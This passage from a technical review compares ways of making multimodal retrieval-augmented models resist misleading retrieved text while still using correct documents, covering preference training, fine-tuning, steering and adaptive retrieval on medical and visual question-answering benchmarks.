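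The three kinds of pair were about equally useful on their own. On IU-Xray, the retrieval system's average score across accuracy and two related measures was 79.56 before preference training. Training on one kind of pair raised it to between 80.19 and 81.30, and training on all three raised it to 85.58. Pairs that teach the model to use reports helped about as much as pairs that teach it to resist them, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on right answers of any kind. The larger number of examples could also explain part of the gain from combining all three kinds.

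In Xia and colleagues' table, combining the pairs where reports helped with those where reports did harm scored higher on both datasets than combining the altered-image pairs with those where reports did harm (83.61 against 82.96 on IU-Xray), although they write that the second combination was the best of the two-way combinations. Examples of helpful retrieval therefore seem worth including.

In plain accuracy, *MMed-RAG* beat *RULE* by 1.70 points on IU-Xray and 0.82 on retinal images, and scored 0.35 lower on MIMIC-CXR.

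Later work has extended preference training to other parts of the prompt. *MCM-DPO* (2025) trains models to describe images using both the image and accompanying text, without simply repeating the text. It builds separate preference pairs that vary the response, the image or the text. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) cites a finding from mDPO, another preference method, that models may ignore the image and rely mainly on text. Altered images are meant to address this problem. *DA-DPO* (2026) warns that this kind of training remains prone to overfitting, especially with imbalanced preference data, and tries to reduce it by accounting for each example's difficulty.

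### Fine-tuning on true and false text

Deng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to produce the right answer without comparing it with a wrong one. Their 1,000 examples were split evenly between text-only tasks, ordinary image questions, and image questions with true, false or irrelevant text. These are the accuracies on photographs, in per cent:

| Text in the prompt | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | after | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | after |
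|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.45 | 77.48 | 85.51 | 84.18 |
| True | 92.32 | 87.56 | 92.76 | 87.01 |
| False | 28.69 | 71.25 | 50.79 | 82.72 |
| Irrelevant | 79.43 | 77.32 | 83.70 | 84.00 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the harm that false text did to Qwen, but it also removed much of the benefit of true text. Qwen's accuracy gain from true text, compared with the image alone, fell from 7.25 points to 2.83. LLaVA kept more of the benefit, with its gain falling from 12.87 points to 10.08.

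Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the text is wrong. For Qwen, fine-tuning costs 5.75 points when the text is true and gains 31.93 when it is false. If a share $f$ of the texts is false, fine-tuning raises accuracy when

$$31.93\,f > 5.75\,(1-f)$$

or when $f$ is above about 15%. For LLaVA, the threshold is about 10%. A system that retrieves another patient's report for most questions would probably benefit, while one that nearly always finds the right encyclopedia article might not.

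The improvement carried over to some other tasks. LLaVA's average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose from 46.44% to 72.29% on the web-page screenshots, but by only 0.60 points on maths problems with figures. Deng and colleagues also found that without text-only examples in the training data, models could start rejecting text indiscriminately.

The false texts in training and testing came from the same generator, GPT-4o, and were short statements about the picture. In *RORA-VLM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2024) used material closer to what a retriever returns. They gave the model two retrieved items and one random irrelevant item, each with an image and text about what it shows, and trained it to answer the question. The model can compare each item's image with the one in the question to judge whether its text applies. With about 10,000 examples, the full system improved accuracy by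 up to 14.36%, though that figure also includes better retrieval and a step that removes irrelevant image tokens. A random item is also easier to reject than an article about a similar building.

Retrieved images can help in medicine too. *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that retrieving X-rays along with their reports worked better than retrieving reports alone. Fine-tuning the model to associate each report with its image raised scores further.

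### Prompting, steering and training compared

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* compares four remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test is the earlier one with two competing false passages, one as text and one as an image of text. As before, a positive gap means that the model favours the image:

| Remedy | Gap with text last, before | after | Gap with image last, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
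| Instruction to consider both | −68.97 | −17.54 | 73.82 | 45.69 |
| Fine-tuning | −68.97 | −67.07 | 73.82 | 52.04 |
| DPO | −68.89 | −88.08 | 68.47 | 65.57 |
| Steering, strongest setting | −38.64 | −86.96 | 77.77 | 60.00 |

Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal states during generation. The vector is the average difference between those states when the model followed the text and when it followed the image. Steering pushed the model towards text in both orders, which reduced one imbalance and increased the other. DPO had a similar effect.

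Lee and colleagues conclude that only fine-tuning had moderate success, but for this model the instruction did better than fine-tuning in both orders. Their stronger objection to prompting is that it made GPT-5.4 less balanced, increasing its gap from 1.80 to 71.26 with text last and from 63.37 to 80.49 with the image last.

Fine-tuning also made the model somewhat less likely to follow false passages without making it less likely to follow true ones. When the model received only an image of a false passage, the share of answers that followed it fell from 92.89% to a still high 83.26%. When the passage was true, the share rose from 80.36% to 83.93%.

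These results are weak evidence about which method would best reduce over-reliance on text. The DPO examples trained the model to reject false passages shown as images, so its shift towards text is unsurprising. Most of the fine-tuning examples had the same aim. DPO also used fewer examples than fine-tuning (1,834 versus 2,620) and a lower learning rate. A fair comparison for this problem would use the same examples of misleading text for both methods.

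### Deciding when to use retrieved material

A system can leave out a document that is likely to do harm, instead of changing how the model treats it. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, MMA-RAG, which searches the web for similar pictures and gives the model a screenshot of the results as a second image.

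MMA-RAG runs the model with and without the screenshot. From each run, it takes the internal state at the last step of the answer and an average of the image states from a middle layer. A small neural network uses these four vectors to predict whether the screenshot corrects the answer, makes it wrong, leaves it right or leaves it wrong. The cautious version uses the screenshot only if the network predicts a correction, and the permissive version uses it unless the network predicts that the screenshot will make the answer wrong.

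The cautious version did better on OK-VQA, and the permissive one did better on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic VQA. The two versions behave differently only when the screenshot is expected to make no difference, so the gaps in accuracy must come from wrong predictions.

Across three models and three datasets, MMA-RAG beat always using the screenshot by 0.1 to 3.4 points, with a median of 0.6. The smallest gain is about three more correct answers out of 3,345 questions. If Du and colleagues picked the better version for each dataset from its test results, these gains are slightly too high. Deciding whether to use the screenshot by asking the model how likely its own answer was to be true did worse than always using it in all nine cases.

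A perfect choice between the two answers would keep every correct closed-book answer and every correction:

$$A_{best} = A + (1-A)\,CR$$

Choosing perfectly when to use retrieved material would raise accuracy above that of always using it by $A \cdot DR$, the share of all answers that retrieval changes from right to wrong. For SkySenseGPT on the satellite images, perfect choices would raise accuracy from 65.74% to 82.8%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on InfoSeek, the gain could not exceed 8.01 points, because the model answers only 8.01% of questions correctly without retrieval. Selective use can therefore help most where the model already reads the images well.

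MMA-RAG doesn't save retrieval or computation, because its classifier needs the model's states from both runs. Its results also don't show that it can detect misleading text documents, since the retrieved material is a screenshot of visually similar pictures. But the text-side states were informative. On InfoSeek, Idefics2-8B scored 19.3% when the classifier used only those states, 17.9% with only the image states and 20.3% with both.

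### Measuring whether models still use correct documents

The over-reliance ratio doesn't measure whether training has made a model ignore correct documents. A model that gave the same answers with or without reports would get the best possible score, zero, even though it made no use of the reports.

In *RULE*'s training pairs for yes-or-no questions, the rejected answer is the one the model gave after reading the reports, so the model could lower the loss by ignoring the reports or even contradicting them. However, the trained model does more than return to its old closed-book answers. On retinal images, its accuracy with ordinary retrieval was 84.81%, compared with 63.03% for the untrained model without reports, so it must have corrected at least 59% of the answers the untrained model got wrong without reports. We can't tell whether the reports or a better reading of the images made the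 difference. Running the trained model without reports would show this and provide the closed-book answers needed to calculate its own degradation and correction rates.

*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) proposes a more sensitive measure, Contextual Preference Gain, which is how much a model's preference for the right answer strengthens when the prompt includes helpful context. A model that ignores correct documents would have a gain near zero, even if its final answers didn't change. The paper's training method rewards this gain directly. The gain can also increase if the model becomes less sure of the right answer without the context, so researchers should report closed-book accuracy alongside it. Training could also encourage over-reliance if the examples include only helpful context and no misleading documents.

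For the X-ray task, the most useful test would compare the patient's own report with another patient's. Researchers could make two versions of each report, one that mentions a nodule and one that says there is none, and measure

$$\Delta = M_{nodule} - M_{none}, \qquad M = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A large $\Delta$ means that the report strongly influences the answer. The prompt would state whose report it is. Suppose that before training, $\Delta$ is 4 for both the patient's own report and another patient's. If it falls to 1 for both, the model has learned to rely less on reports in general. If it falls to 1 for the other patient's report but stays at 4 for the patient's own, the model has learned which report applies.
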